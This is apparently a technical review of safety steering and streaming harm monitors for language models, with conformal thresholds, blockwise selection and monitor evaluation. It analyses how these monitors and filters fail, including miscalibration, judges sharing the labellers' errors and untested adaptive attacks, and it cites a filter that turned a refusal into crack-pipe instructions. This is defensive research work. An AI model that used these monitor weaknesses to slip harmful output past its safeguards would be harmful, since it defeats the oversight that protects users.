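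A prefix's value is the average of its next tokens' values, so if the prefix has a value of at least $c$, at least one next token does too. The filter can therefore always continue. A finished answer has a value of 1 or 0, and the filter rejects any answer with a value of 0. So for any threshold $c > 0$, an exact filter would produce only safe answers to prompts whose initial chance of a safe answer is at least $c$.

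Einbinder and colleagues present the threshold as a trade-off between safety and staying close to the base model. This trade-off comes mostly from the classifier's errors. If its scores were exact, a threshold of 0.01 would block every unsafe ending and disturb very few safe answers. But a learned classifier cannot reliably tell a 1 per cent chance of safety from none, so the threshold has to be high enough to catch unsafe answers that the classifier overrates.

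### Bounding the share of safe answers disturbed

A *false intervention* occurs when the filter rejects a token in a base-model answer that would have been safe. The steered text matches the base model's until the first rejection, so the false-intervention rate is the share of safe base-model answers whose value falls below $c$ at some point.

Across all of the base model's answers, the value is a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present one. False interventions involve only answers that end safely, and in those the value tends to rise. The proof therefore uses the odds of an unsafe answer, $(1-V)/V$, which stay level on average among safe answers.

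Take a prefix with a value of 0.5, followed equally often by a token that raises the value to 0.8 or one that lowers it to 0.2. Among the answers that end safely, 80 per cent took the first token. Their average value after the token is $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$, up from 0.5. The odds of an unsafe answer started at 1 and are now 0.25 or 4, with an average of

$$0.8 \times 0.25 + 0.2 \times 4 = 1.$$

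This is no coincidence. By Bayes' rule, each token multiplies the odds by how much more common it is in unsafe answers than in safe ones. Averaged over safe answers, that factor is

$$\sum_v P(v \mid \text{safe})\,\frac{P(v \mid \text{unsafe})}{P(v \mid \text{safe})} = \sum_v P(v \mid \text{unsafe}) = 1.$$

The odds therefore behave like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with £1 and stops on reaching £10 still has £1 on average, so the chance of reaching £10 is at most one in ten. Ville's inequality (1939) generalizes this bound to any non-negative martingale, whenever it reaches the higher level.

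If the prompt's chance of a safe answer is $p$, the odds start at $(1-p)/p$. The value falls below $c$ when the odds exceed $(1-c)/c$. Dividing the first by the second gives the bound:

$$P(\text{value ever falls below } c \mid \text{safe answer}) \le \frac{c}{1-c} \times \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

For $c = 0.3$ and $p = 0.84$ on every prompt, this is $0.429 \times 0.190 = 0.082$. At most about 8 per cent of safe answers would be disturbed. Other thresholds give these bounds:

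| Threshold $c$ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most safe answers disturbed | 2% | 8% | 19% | 44% |

When prompts differ, the theorem averages $(1-p)/p$ over the prompts of the safe answers, which gives the overall ratio of unsafe to safe answers. The 8 per cent bound therefore needs only an overall safety rate of 84 per cent. But the false interventions can be spread very unevenly across prompts. If half the prompts have $p = 0.99$ and half have $p = 0.69$, the bound is 0.4 per cent for the first group and 19 per cent for the second. People who ask legitimate questions about dangerous subjects would receive most of the false interventions.

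The formula also shows why a filter works better for enforcing safety than for producing a rare style. If the base model writes a harsh answer one time in ten, $(1-p)/p$ is 9, and keeping the bound at 9 per cent requires a threshold of about 0.01. The filter would then remove little except tokens that make a harsh answer nearly impossible.

### Setting the threshold for a learned classifier

The bound depends on the odds staying level on average, and a learned classifier's estimates may not. Small errors matter because a single low score triggers a rejection. If a classifier wrongly scored one token in a thousand below the threshold, independently each time, it would reject at least one token in 26 per cent of safe 300-token answers.

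Good average calibration would not solve this. In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) use the same odds to monitor AI agents, and they point out that calibrated scores do not by themselves guarantee any false-alarm rate. Einbinder and colleagues' classifier was also poorly calibrated, with predicted probabilities that differed from the observed frequencies by 13 to 20 percentage points on average. Part of the gap probably comes from the training loss, which gives unsafe answers a weight of 0.7 and safe ones 0.3. Those weights alone would turn a true 0.84 probability that an answer is safe into a prediction of 0.69.

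The solution is to choose the threshold from data, with a technique that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Conformal Risk Control*. For a target rate $\alpha$, the procedure is as follows:

1. Let the base model answer a set of held-out prompts without steering, and keep only the safe answers.
2. Run the classifier over each one and record its lowest score at any token.
3. Sort these minimum scores from lowest to highest.
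4. With $n$ safe answers, multiply $n+1$ by $\alpha$, round down to a whole number $k$, and use the $k$-th lowest minimum as the threshold.

Einbinder and colleagues used 1,000 held-out examples per dataset, of which 79 to 86 per cent were safe. With 860 safe answers and a target of 5 per cent, $861 \times 0.05$ rounds down to 43, so the threshold is the 43rd lowest of their minimum scores. A new safe answer is equally likely to take any of the 861 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is $43/861$, or just under 5 per cent.

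This argument holds however accurate the classifier is, but it assumes that the new safe answer is *exchangeable* with the held-out ones, meaning that their order carries no information. In practice, the prompts must come from the same source, and the same base model must answer them with the same settings. The theorem also requires that raising the threshold never reduces the number of disturbed answers, which is true here because each answer has a fixed minimum score.

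The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets. With 860 answers, the true error rate for any one set is typically within about 0.7 percentage points of 5 per cent. Sadhuka and colleagues choose a stricter threshold, so that the rate stays below the target for a chosen share of calibration sets. If that share is 95 per cent, their rule would allow about 32 of the 860 answers to fall on the wrong side of the threshold, instead of 42.

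A change in the prompts is a more serious problem. Angelopoulos and colleagues bound the resulting increase in the error rate by adding up how far each calibration example's distribution differs from the new example's. With 860 calibration examples, a difference of only 0.001 each adds 86 percentage points, which makes the bound useless, although the actual rate may rise much less. They also show how to reweight the calibration examples when the shift in prompts is known, but it is unlikely to be known when users deliberately look for weaknesses.

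The procedure also does not guarantee any improvement in safety. A classifier that assigned random scores would still disturb only 5 per cent of safe answers, but would catch only about 5 per cent of unsafe ones.

### Safety, helpfulness and similarity

Einbinder and colleagues used three base models: Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B. The prompts came from HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, three public datasets for safety research. The classifier was a small network that took the base model's hidden states as input. It was trained on 16 or 24 answers to each of 5,000 prompts, and each token received its answer's label.

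They compared the filter with unsteered decoding and with three other methods that used the same classifier. Controlled decoding is Mudgal and colleagues' exponential rule. ARGS adds a multiple of the value to each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. CARDS accepts or rejects candidates at random, but it is more likely to accept those with higher scores, and its standard rises as the answer gets longer.

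The table shows the filter's results as percentages, with 40 candidates per token. "Unchanged" is the share of answers identical to the base model's.

| Target rate of false interventions | HH-RLHF: safe | Helpful | Unchanged | BeaverTails: safe | Helpful | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 84 | – | 100 | 86 | – | 100 |
| 5% | 83.0 | 50.0 | 83 | 86.5 | 57.0 | 85 |
| 25% | 89.5 | 47.5 | 64 | 85.5 | 55.5 | 69 |
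| 45% | 93.5 | 45.0 | 44 | 90.0 | 56.0 | 48 |
| 65% | 96.0 | 43.0 | 31 | 92.5 | 51.0 | 31 |
| 85% | 96.0 | 42.0 | 13 | 95.0 | 47.0 | 15 |

The measured false-intervention rate closely followed the target on all three datasets, so the calibration worked. But at a target of 5 per cent, the filter made answers no safer. The standard errors for safety are 1 to 3 points, and safety clearly improved on both datasets only at targets that allow the filter to disturb at least about half of safe answers.

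The filter stepped in on most unsafe answers but did not make them safe often enough to matter. On HH-RLHF, the 5 per cent setting changed 17 per cent of all answers. If it changed 5 per cent of the safe ones, it must have changed about three quarters of the unsafe ones. The same calculation gives a similar figure for BeaverTails. At a low threshold, the replacement token only has to look slightly less dangerous, and the same base model then continues from it.

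The published examples show that, at this setting, the filter can steer a model away from a harmful answer or into one. When asked for tips for a jewel thief, Mistral offered "advice" and went on to discuss planning a heist. The filter replaced that word with "tips", and the answer turned to jewellery appraisal. In another case, the base model declined to explain how to make a crack pipe. The filter rejected a token in that safe answer, and the new continuation described how people construct one. A false intervention can therefore make a safe answer harmful, as well as worsen its style.

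Across the datasets, the filter kept answers much closer to the base model's than the other three methods, and gave the best balance of safety and similarity. Its balance of safety and helpfulness was about as good as theirs, and sometimes better, but it had no advantage in helpfulness on PKU-SafeRLHF. When Einbinder and colleagues looked only at safe answers, the filter lost little helpfulness or similarity, while the other methods lost more of both.

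The similarity measure favours the filter, however, because it compares each steered answer with one particular answer from the base model. The filter keeps the base model's first draw whenever it passes, so it reproduces many answers word for word. The other methods choose tokens by a different procedure and changed every answer. Controlled decoding changed every answer even at a strength of 0.2, where it can alter the odds between two tokens by at most 22 per cent. Two independent answers from the unsteered base model would also differ, so their similarity would be a fairer reference point.

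The judge counted an answer as helpful if it did what the user asked, even when the request was for help with a crime, and counted refusals as unhelpful. Some of the fall in helpfulness from 50 to 42 per cent on HH-RLHF is therefore an intended effect of a safety filter.

Fewer than 10 per cent of answers needed the fallback in step 5 at every setting except the 85 per cent target on HH-RLHF, where 68 per cent did. Using 10 or 80 candidates instead of 40 had no clear effect on safety or helpfulness. On HH-RLHF, generation slowed from 69 tokens per second at the 5 per cent target to 45 at the 85 per cent target, and the other methods ran at similar speeds.

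### Errors in the classifier

A filter uses each estimate only to decide whether a token passes, so an error matters only if it moves a token across the threshold. With $c = 0.3$, errors of up to 0.1 would change nothing for candidates A, B and C. With $c = 0.45$, an error of that size could make B fail, which would raise A's probability from 0.625 to 1. Under the exponential rule, errors of up to 0.1 can move at most 0.10 of the probability between tokens at a strength of 2, and at most 0.46 at a strength of 10. Whether the filter or the exponential rule is more robust therefore depends on the strength and on how many tokens lie near the threshold.

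Einbinder and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the filter picks tokens with a higher average value than the exponential rule does when errors push every estimate towards the threshold. In one of their simulations, 50 equally likely tokens have values spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the threshold is 0.65. The filter requires every token's estimate to reach 0.65, but they set the exponential rule's strength so that only the average estimate is 0.65. This stricter requirement gives the filter a lead of 0.18 in average value even without errors (0.83 compared with 0.65). The lead shrinks to 0.17 with errors of 0.05 and to 0.11 with errors of 0.2. The filter also departs much further from the base model, with a KL divergence of about 1.0 compared with 0.14.

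In one experiment, they added random noise to the classifier's scores at five levels, from none to twice the scores' usual variation within an answer. The filter produced a higher share of safe answers than controlled decoding in 14 of 15 comparisons. The table shows the percentage of safe answers at three of the five noise levels.

| Dataset | Method | No noise | Noise equal to usual variation | Twice that |
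|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Filter | 93.5 | 92.5 | 94.5 |
| HH-RLHF | Controlled decoding | 90.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Filter | 93.5 | 85.0 | 87.5 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Controlled decoding | 79.5 | 82.5 | 79.5 |
| BeaverTails | Filter | 92.5 | 89.0 | 89.5 |
| BeaverTails | Controlled decoding | 88.5 | 90.0 | 87.0 |

The filter was already ahead without noise. From no noise to the highest level, it lost 2.7 points on average, while controlled decoding lost 1.0. Controlled decoding ran at a strength of 0.2 throughout, so it relied little on the noisy scores. The filter's target rates of 45 to 85 per cent allow far more intervention. Its 14 wins show that it was safer at these settings, but they are weak evidence that it tolerates errors better.

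### The same model as labeller and judge

Llama 3.1 8B, one of the three base models, labelled the classifier's training answers and also judged whether the steered answers were safe and helpful. The classifier therefore scored better if it learned this model's mistakes. The false-intervention guarantee likewise applies to answers that are safe according to the labels, whether or not a person would agree.

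Some of those verdicts follow unusual rules. Under the judge's instructions, an answer is unsafe if it contains an explicit slur, even if it quotes the slur to condemn it. A filter can score well under this rule by rejecting certain words.

Einbinder and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with their own on 280 answers, half of them safe and half unsafe, and agreed with it on 91.4 per cent. That is good agreement, but the judge's error rate is still large relative to the effect. If it were wrong equally often about safe and unsafe answers, it would mistakenly flag 8.6 per cent of safe answers. Yet at the 45 per cent target on HH-RLHF, it flagged only 6.5 per cent of the filter's answers in total. Either the judge rarely flags safe answers, or the filter has partly learned to avoid text that the judge wrongly flags. Verdicts from people, or from a stronger model that had no part in the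 labelling, would help distinguish these explanations.

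## Choosing between longer continuations and stopping an answer early

For a 300-token answer, token-by-token steering with 20 candidates requires 6,000 classifier scores. Choosing among six 30-token continuations at a time requires only 60. A monitor that checks for problems requires at most 300, one for each token the base model writes.

### Keeping the best of several blocks

Mudgal and colleagues proposed *blockwise* selection, which builds an answer by repeating three steps:

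1. From the current prefix, the base model writes $K$ separate continuations of $M$ tokens each.
2. The classifier scores the prefix together with each continuation.
3. The program keeps the continuation with the highest score and discards the others.

The answer is complete when the program keeps a continuation that contains the end-of-answer token. If a block is as long as the whole answer, the method is ordinary best-of-$K$ sampling. It doesn't use the base model's probabilities, so it also works with a model that returns only text, as long as that model can continue a partial answer.

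The first experiments, from 2023 and 2024, used a small PaLM 2 model. When the goal was longer replies, choosing among six candidates per block produced replies about as long as choosing the best of 50 complete replies, at about the same KL divergence.

In a simple model, choosing the best of six candidates at each block can raise the score about as much as choosing the best of 50 complete replies. Suppose a reply has three blocks, and each adds an independent, normally distributed amount to the score, with a standard deviation of 1. The best of six draws is on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing at every block gains $3 \times 1.27 = 3.8$. The scores of complete replies have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$, and the best of 50 is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, which gains 3.9. Blockwise selection needs fewer candidates because it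 can add a good ending to a good beginning, while some complete replies that begin well end badly. The usual upper bound on KL divergence is $\ln K - (K-1)/K$ for each choice among $K$ candidates, which totals about 2.9 for both methods.

All of this requires a reasonably accurate scorer. In the same test, the scorer trained on final scores did clearly worse at choosing blocks than the CD-Q scorer. Mudgal and colleagues suspect this was because its predictions were noisier.

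Token-by-token steering improved helpfulness and harmlessness only a little. Blockwise selection improved them substantially, though best-of-$K$ did better. Best-of-$K$ had the advantage of ranking finished answers with the reward model itself, which matched human preferences more often than either prefix scorer did.

Choosing between blocks probably works better than choosing between single tokens because one token usually changes the value very little. Successive changes in value are uncorrelated, so the typical change over a 32-token block is $\sqrt{32} \approx 5.7$ times the change over one token. Suppose a token typically changes the value by 0.02 and the scorer's typical error is 0.05. The error is then larger than most differences between tokens, but smaller than the typical difference of 0.11 between blocks. If values are normally distributed and errors are independent, gentle steering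 gains about 2.5 times as much by block as by token at the same KL divergence. With exact scores, the gains would be equal.

Mudgal and colleagues tested blocks of up to 32 tokens and found that longer blocks gave a better balance between win rate and KL divergence. They didn't test even longer blocks because those would lose their efficiency advantage over best-of-$K$. Part of the trend may come from how they measured KL divergence. They added up the upper bound over all blocks, so halving the block length doubles the total. This bound can be much too high for short blocks, because when the base model gives almost all the probability to one sequence for the next few tokens, the candidates are nearly identical and the true divergence is close to zero.

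Blockwise selection can also supplement fine-tuning. Choosing among eight candidates per block from a base model fine-tuned by DPO worked about as well as choosing among 32 from the original model.

### More candidates at the start

*Adaptive Blockwise Search* later tested whether every block needs the same number of candidates. It favors generating more candidates for earlier blocks while keeping the total fixed, for example 6, 3, 2 and 1 for four blocks instead of 3 for each. The tests covered eight models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters on four tasks, with GPT-4.1 as judge. This schedule had a higher win rate than choosing the best of 30 complete answers in 31 of 32 comparisons, by 1 to 24 points.

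The argument for front-loading is that candidates differ most at the start. The variance of their reward scores fell by 46 per cent from the first block to the second, and by more than 75 per cent by the fourth. Some of this fall is automatic, because candidates for the fourth block share the same first three blocks.

The schedule has a modest effect. In a version that keeps several partial answers at once, sampling more candidates in the early blocks beat an equal split by 2 to 5 points of win rate on four models, where each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points. A schedule that sampled most of the candidates near the end did worst on all four. Sampling nearly all of them in the first block also did badly.

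### What the user waits for

Token-by-token steering lets a user read each token as soon as the program chooses it, but a block can't appear until all its candidates are complete and the classifier has scored them. At 50 tokens per second, with the candidates running in parallel, the first 32-token block takes about 0.6 seconds, and later blocks arrive at the same interval. With best-of-$K$ sampling, a 300-token answer takes six seconds to appear, and a 4,096-token block, as in Wang and colleagues' search through maths solutions, takes 82 seconds.

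The provider also pays for the discarded text. A 300-token answer with six candidates per block requires generating 1,800 tokens, compared with 15,000 for the best of 50 complete answers. If the candidates can't run in parallel, the user also waits longer.

### Watching a single answer

A monitor avoids this extra computation by scoring the base model's single answer as it is generated and stopping it if the risk looks too high. Rejecting suspicious prompts would take even less computation, but it blocks many harmless answers. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, gave 6,000 prompts to seven models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. About 53 per cent of the prompts were labelled malicious, but only 8.5 per cent drew a harmful answer from any of the models.

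*From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the Streaming Content Monitor (SCM), a separate language model that gives every token a harmfulness score. Its training set, FineHarm, has about 29,000 answers with a label for every word. A language model first marked the harmful sentences, then a program labelled every noun, verb and adjective in those sentences as harmful and all other words as benign. This method is crude, since it labels even a harmless noun as harmful if it appears in a harmful sentence. But it does teach the monitor some prediction, because an early word's label depends on the whole sentence.

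The loss has three parts:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{token}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{answer}} + \beta L_{\text{logic}}, \qquad L_{\text{logic}} = -\log\big(1 - a + a\,m\big).$$

The first two losses are cross-entropy losses for the word labels and the whole-answer label. In the third, $a$ is the predicted probability that the whole answer is harmful, and $m$ is the highest score of any token in it. If $a = 0.9$ and $m = 0.2$, the third loss is 1.27, because the monitor gives the whole answer a high probability of being harmful but gives every token a low score. Raising $m$ to 0.95 reduces the loss to 0.05.

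Li, Sheng and colleagues also intend the rule to work in reverse, so that a benign answer has no harmful tokens, but the formula hardly enforces this. For example, with $a = 0.1$ and $m = 0.95$, the loss is only 0.005. The 7-billion-parameter version's results fit this asymmetry. Adding the third term raised the share of harmful answers caught from 92.4 to 97.2 per cent, but also raised false alarms on benign answers from 0.7 to 2.3 per cent.

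SCM stops an answer once $k$ of its tokens have scores above a threshold. As $k$ rises from 1 to 10, precision (the share of stopped answers that are harmful) rises from about 0.84 to 0.98, while the share of harmful answers caught falls from 0.99 to 0.91. The count never resets, so mistaken high scores add up over a long answer. If each benign token independently had a 1 in 200 chance of a high score, $k = 5$ would stop 2 per cent of benign 300-token answers but 97 per cent of benign 2,000-token ones.

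On average, SCM stops a harmful answer after reading 18 per cent of it. Harmful answers in FineHarm average about 415 words, so roughly 75 words appear before the stop, though not all of them are harmful.

For comparison, Li, Sheng and colleagues trained a model of the same size on complete answers and applied it to every prefix. It caught 98.4 per cent of harmful answers but also stopped 36.8 per cent of benign ones. A rule that stopped every answer to a harmful prompt would perform almost the same on FineHarm, catching 98.8 per cent of harmful answers and stopping 37.5 per cent of benign ones, so this model may have reacted mainly to the prompt.

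### Cheaper labels and cheaper monitors

Labeling individual words is laborious, and a separate monitor needs its own computing power. *Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems with a 20-million-parameter network that reads the base model's hidden states and keeps a running memory of the answer. The models it will protect wrote the 268,000 answers in its dataset, and another language model, Kimi-K2, gave most of these answers one label each.

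Kelp's loss trains the classifier to score the first ten tokens as benign and the last ten according to the answer's label. In between, it penalises changes in the score, especially falls in predicted harm. This greatly reduces false alarms from brief spikes. On one dataset, the same network with an ordinary loss had an F1 score (which combines precision with the share of harmful answers caught) of 0.84 when only the last token counted, but 0.51 when any token could stop the answer. Kelp's loss raised the second figure to 0.83.

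However, the loss does little to determine when the score should rise. A score that rises once from 0 to 1 has the same total change whether it rises at token 11 or token 400. Training the scores for the first ten tokens towards "benign" also discourages an early warning when the opening already shows that the answer will be harmful.

*PGuard*, from November 2026, also reads the base model's hidden states, but it learns from labels for segments of an answer. Its text data has about 229,000 examples, and the loss applies to positions near the end of each segment.

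In *Predict, Don't React* (2026), Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues trained their monitor, StreamGuard, to predict value directly. For each training prefix, four language models wrote four continuations each, and the target was the average harmfulness of the 16. Using the maximum as the target instead of the average caught more harmful answers in time, but raised the false-alarm rate from 4.5 to 6.8 per cent.

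Mishra and colleagues tested how well classifiers score prefixes when trained with only whole-answer labels and no special training for prefixes. They fine-tuned five existing classifiers on complete answers, then scored each test answer at every tenth of its length. The full collection has 41,944 answers, of which 3.7 per cent are harmful. The table shows the results for their best classifier, Llama Guard, alongside the four monitors.

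| Monitor | Harmful answers caught | False alarms | Added time or cost | Text before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCM, 7 billion | 97% | 2.3% of benign answers | A second 7-billion model | 18% of the answer on average |
| Kelp | About 88% | About 5% of benign answers | 0.42 ms per token | Test replaced the whole answer |
| *PGuard*, 9-billion base model | F1 of 0.86 | 2.5% of ordinary answers | Up to 2.9% lower throughput across base models | Under 10% for 86% of alarms |
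| StreamGuard, 8 billion | 95% | 4.5% of benign answers with risky wording | 2.4–9.5 ms per decision across the monitors tested | 93% caught by the end of the first harmful sentence |
| Llama Guard at checkpoints | 88%, complete answers | 1.1%, complete answers | Monitor never run | Monitor never run |

Kelp's 88 per cent comes from a test in which it cut the share of harmful answers from 16.5 to 2.0 per cent. Its false-alarm rate is an estimate based on this result and its F1 score, assuming both were measured on the same answers.

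The rows come from different test sets, and scores depend heavily on the test set. When *PGuard* retested SCM, SCM's F1 score was 0.97 on FineHarm but averaged 0.78 over eight datasets. On ordinary conversations from the WildChat collection, SCM stopped 9.1 per cent of answers and *PGuard* stopped 4.7 per cent.

*PGuard* is also one of the few systems here tested on a large base model. Its F1 score on text answers was about the same with a base model of 122 billion parameters as with one of 9 billion. The tests used fixed sets of prompts, so they do not measure how well it resists attackers who adapt to it over several turns.

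### How early an alarm really comes

Early alarms are partly due to the test data. In StreamGuard's timing test, the first harmful sentence was the first sentence of the answer in 91 per cent of cases. A monitor can do well on this test by recognising a dangerous request and an answer that begins by agreeing to it. Harm that appears late in a long, otherwise useful answer is a harder test.

Mishra and colleagues separated the prompt's contribution to classifier performance from the answer's. They measured precision averaged over all possible thresholds, for which guessing would score about 0.04. Llama Guard scored 0.05 from the prompt alone, about 0.78 with the first 30 per cent of the answer, and 0.885 with the whole answer. The other four classifiers scored 0.38 to 0.51 from the prompt alone and 0.65 to 0.71 with the whole answer. The beginning of an answer therefore adds a lot of information,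 even for classifiers trained only on complete answers.

A live system could not use these checkpoints as they stand, because an answer's final length is unknown until it ends. Checks after a fixed number of tokens would work. Each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm, so the false-alarm rate for complete answers probably underestimates the rate for a monitor that checks repeatedly. As with token filters, the threshold can be set using the highest risk score in each harmless answer.

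A short buffer can keep harmful text from the user even when the classifier flags it slightly late. *SentGuard* (2026) checks each sentence while the base model continues writing, and releases only sentences that pass. At 50 tokens per second, waiting for a 25-token sentence delays the text by about half a second, plus the time for the check. Judging whole sentences also avoids some of the unstable decisions that come from judging fragments. But a one-sentence buffer can't hold back text whose harm becomes clear only three sentences later.

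### Stop, resample or redirect

When harm is rare, even a low false-alarm rate produces mostly false alarms. If one answer in a thousand is harmful, SCM's rates would mean stopping about 23 harmless answers for every harmful one. Stopping immediately therefore makes sense when a few more words could do serious harm. In other cases, the program can pause while a slower, more accurate model checks the answer.

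*PGuard* tested this arrangement. The first model flagged about 61 of roughly 28,600 ordinary answers, and the second confirmed only 16 of those. The second model cannot catch anything the first one misses. The percentages from a test with jailbreak prompts are consistent with the system catching 19 of only 22 harmful answers, with or without the second check.

Resampling is worthwhile when the text before the flagged passage could still lead to a good answer. The program returns to the last acceptable prefix and samples again from the base model. If half of the continuations from there are safe, five attempts will all fail only 3 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent if one in twenty is safe. A classifier trained to predict whether the finished answer will be safe estimates the chance of a safe continuation directly, but one trained to detect harm in the text so far does not. Resampling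 works only for text still in the buffer, since the user has already read the rest.

When safe continuations are rare, redirecting the answer is better. Li, Sheng and colleagues suggest refusing or switching to another model, and a refusal can include a safe alternative to the user's request. The monitor should keep running afterwards, because a new continuation can be worse than the old one, as sometimes happened with Einbinder and colleagues' filter.

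For preferences such as "playful" or "concise", choosing between blocks is better because stopping would leave the user with an unfinished answer. Stopping is still useful for candidates the user doesn't see, since a program can abandon weak ones early to save computation, as Maystre and colleagues did with maths solutions.

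## Testing the classifier and the steered text

All of these methods use scores for unfinished text, and a classifier's accuracy on finished answers is a poor guide to the quality of those scores. Maystre and colleagues compared a classifier trained in the usual way, on only the last token of each text, with one trained with the final-label loss at every position. On complete medical abstracts, the two were almost equally accurate, at 80.6 and 81.1 per cent. After four tokens, the first was right 16.7 per cent of the time and the second 30.5 per cent. Always guessing the most common subject would have been right 16.0 per cent of the time.

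Mudgal and colleagues' two prefix scorers agreed with human preferences on pairs of finished answers about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for the reward model. Mudgal and colleagues call good performance on this test "necessary but not sufficient". The test can show that a scorer learned little from its labels, but it checks scores only at the last position. A scorer with a modest result can still be useful for steering, since these two improved answers when used to choose between blocks.

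### Accuracy and calibration at each position

A better test measures accuracy at fixed positions, such as after 5, 20, 50 and 200 tokens. The answers should come from the base model, on new prompts and without any instruction, because the classifier has to predict how those answers end. The test should count positions from the start of the answer, since "halfway through" depends on the answer's final length, which is unknown during generation.

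Su and colleagues' accuracy figures, which were highest for "elementary level" and just above 50 per cent for "playful", are averages over all positions, so they don't show how accuracy changes over the course of an answer. A classifier that guessed throughout the first 60 per cent of every answer and was always right afterwards would also average 50 per cent, but it would be no help with the early choices.

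Su and colleagues found that a 1-billion-parameter classifier did no better than their 160-million-parameter one, but this comparison may understate the benefit of size. They tried three learning rates for each model, and the larger model did best at the lowest, so an even lower rate might have improved it.

Accuracy also ignores how confident the predictions are. A classifier is well calibrated if its predictions match the observed frequencies, so about 70 per cent of the prefixes with a prediction near 0.7 should lead to an answer in the class. Two common measures are the *Brier score* and *expected calibration error*. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 or 0). Expected calibration error groups similar predictions and averages the gap between each group's mean prediction and its observed frequency. With 200 answers in a group, the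 observed frequency has a standard error of up to 3.5 percentage points. Prefixes of the same answer share one outcome, so each answer should count only once at each position.

*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found that leading scorers of partial reasoning often overestimate the chance of success. It also notes that a scorer can rank prefixes perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Poor calibration harms steering when it changes the ratio between candidates' scores. Suppose the true probabilities after two candidate tokens are 0.6 and 0.2. A classifier that predicts 0.3 and 0.1 keeps the ratio at 3, so reweighting gives the same result as it would with the true probabilities. A classifier that predicts 0.36 and 0.04 raises the ratio to 9, which has the same effect as doubling the steering strength.

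Calibration matters more when a program uses the prediction to decide how many answers to sample. If the predicted chance of success is 0.5 per attempt, seven attempts should give a 99 per cent chance of at least one good answer. If the true chance is 0.1, seven attempts give only a 52 per cent chance, and reaching 99 per cent takes 44 attempts. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) describes setting the number of attempts from a chosen quantile of the estimated success probability. A low quantile would guard against overestimates.

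### Drift from one token to the next

When the base model writes without steering, the average of a correct classifier's predictions stays the same from one position to the next. You can test this by running the classifier over a few thousand unsteered answers and plotting the mean prediction at each position. The plot should be a flat line at the share of answers in the class.

Finished answers must stay in the average, with their final label of 1 or 0. Suppose half the answers are concise and stop at 50 tokens, while the rest are verbose and run to 1,000. If the average covered only unfinished answers, the mean prediction for "concise" would fall from 0.5 to 0 after token 50, even with a perfect classifier.

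A flat line can hide errors that cancel out, so the test should also group prefixes by their current prediction. Nikulkov's models would fail this grouped test, because high midway scores tended to rise further and low ones to fall further. With a vocabulary-wide head, the test can compare each prediction with the weighted average of the predictions after every possible next token.

Overly large changes are also a sign of incorrect predictions. When predictions are correct, successive changes are uncorrelated, so their average squares add up to the variance of the final outcome, which is at most 0.25 for a yes/no label. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every prediction increases each squared change by 0.005 on average. Over 300 tokens, that adds 1.5, or six times the maximum. Maystre and colleagues measured a related quantity, the KL divergence between successive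 predictions, and found that it was much larger for the final-label classifier than for TC-λ.

A classifier that always predicts the class's overall share can pass all of these drift tests if answers inside and outside the class have similar lengths, so the tests are only informative when accuracy is measured too.

### Alternative next tokens

Neither test shows directly whether the classifier prefers the right token. For that, the base model has to continue from the alternatives:

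1. Take 100 prefixes from new answers, and choose two likely next tokens at each for which the classifier's predictions differ.
2. Let the base model finish the answer 100 times from each token, without steering.
3. Label the 20,000 finished answers and compare the success rates with the predictions.

For one pair of tokens, the difference in success rates has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, which is too large to judge most pairs individually. The average difference over all 100 pairs has a standard error of about 0.7 points. If the classifier predicted an average advantage of 10 points for its preferred token and the real advantage is 5, it exaggerates differences about twofold, so a steering strength near 0.5 is a sensible place to start. If the real advantage is zero, steering won't help at any strength.

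This test uses the most resources and is the closest to what steering does. A smaller version uses prefixes from a few positions where early choices matter most.

### Judging the steered text

The judge should not have been used to label the training data, because the classifier may have learned the judge's mistakes. A judge can also influence the result if it is used to tune the steering strengths. In their tests of combined preferences, Su and colleagues chose one set of strengths using the reward model and another using GPT-4o-mini, then reported results for each set from the same judge used to choose it. Fixing the strengths before the final judge scores any text avoids this problem.

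Human judges need checking as well. The six students in Su and colleagues' study agreed with the majority verdict 73 per cent of the time on average. Each student's vote helps to form the majority, so even six people tossing coins would agree with their own majority about 66 per cent of the time.

The judge may also score only the preference. For "elementary level", Su and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to ignore correctness and helpfulness. The prompt in one of their published examples requests the layers of TCP/IP, the standard model of internet communication, with one protocol for each. The concise answer gives four layers with protocols. The elementary-level answer compares the model to a cake, lists the seven layers of a different model and names no protocols, but it could still win on simplicity. The mistake may have come from Tulu-7B itself rather than from steering, so a test of correctness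 should include the unsteered answer.

To measure how much steering has changed the text, the program can record, for each token it chooses, the log of the ratio between the steered probability and the base model's probability. Summing these logs over each answer and averaging the sums over many answers gives an estimate of the KL divergence with almost no extra computation. Block selection and backtracking don't provide the steered probability, so the change has to be measured with a bound on the divergence or a measure of similarity between texts. Comparing methods at equal KL divergence is fairer than comparing each at the steering strength that suits it best.

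Perplexity under a separate language model is a rough check on fluency. Repetitive text can also have very low perplexity because it is easy to predict, so it helps to count repeated phrases and read a sample of the output. Delay measurements should include both the time until the user sees the first word and the speed after that, using the same hardware and number of simultaneous requests.

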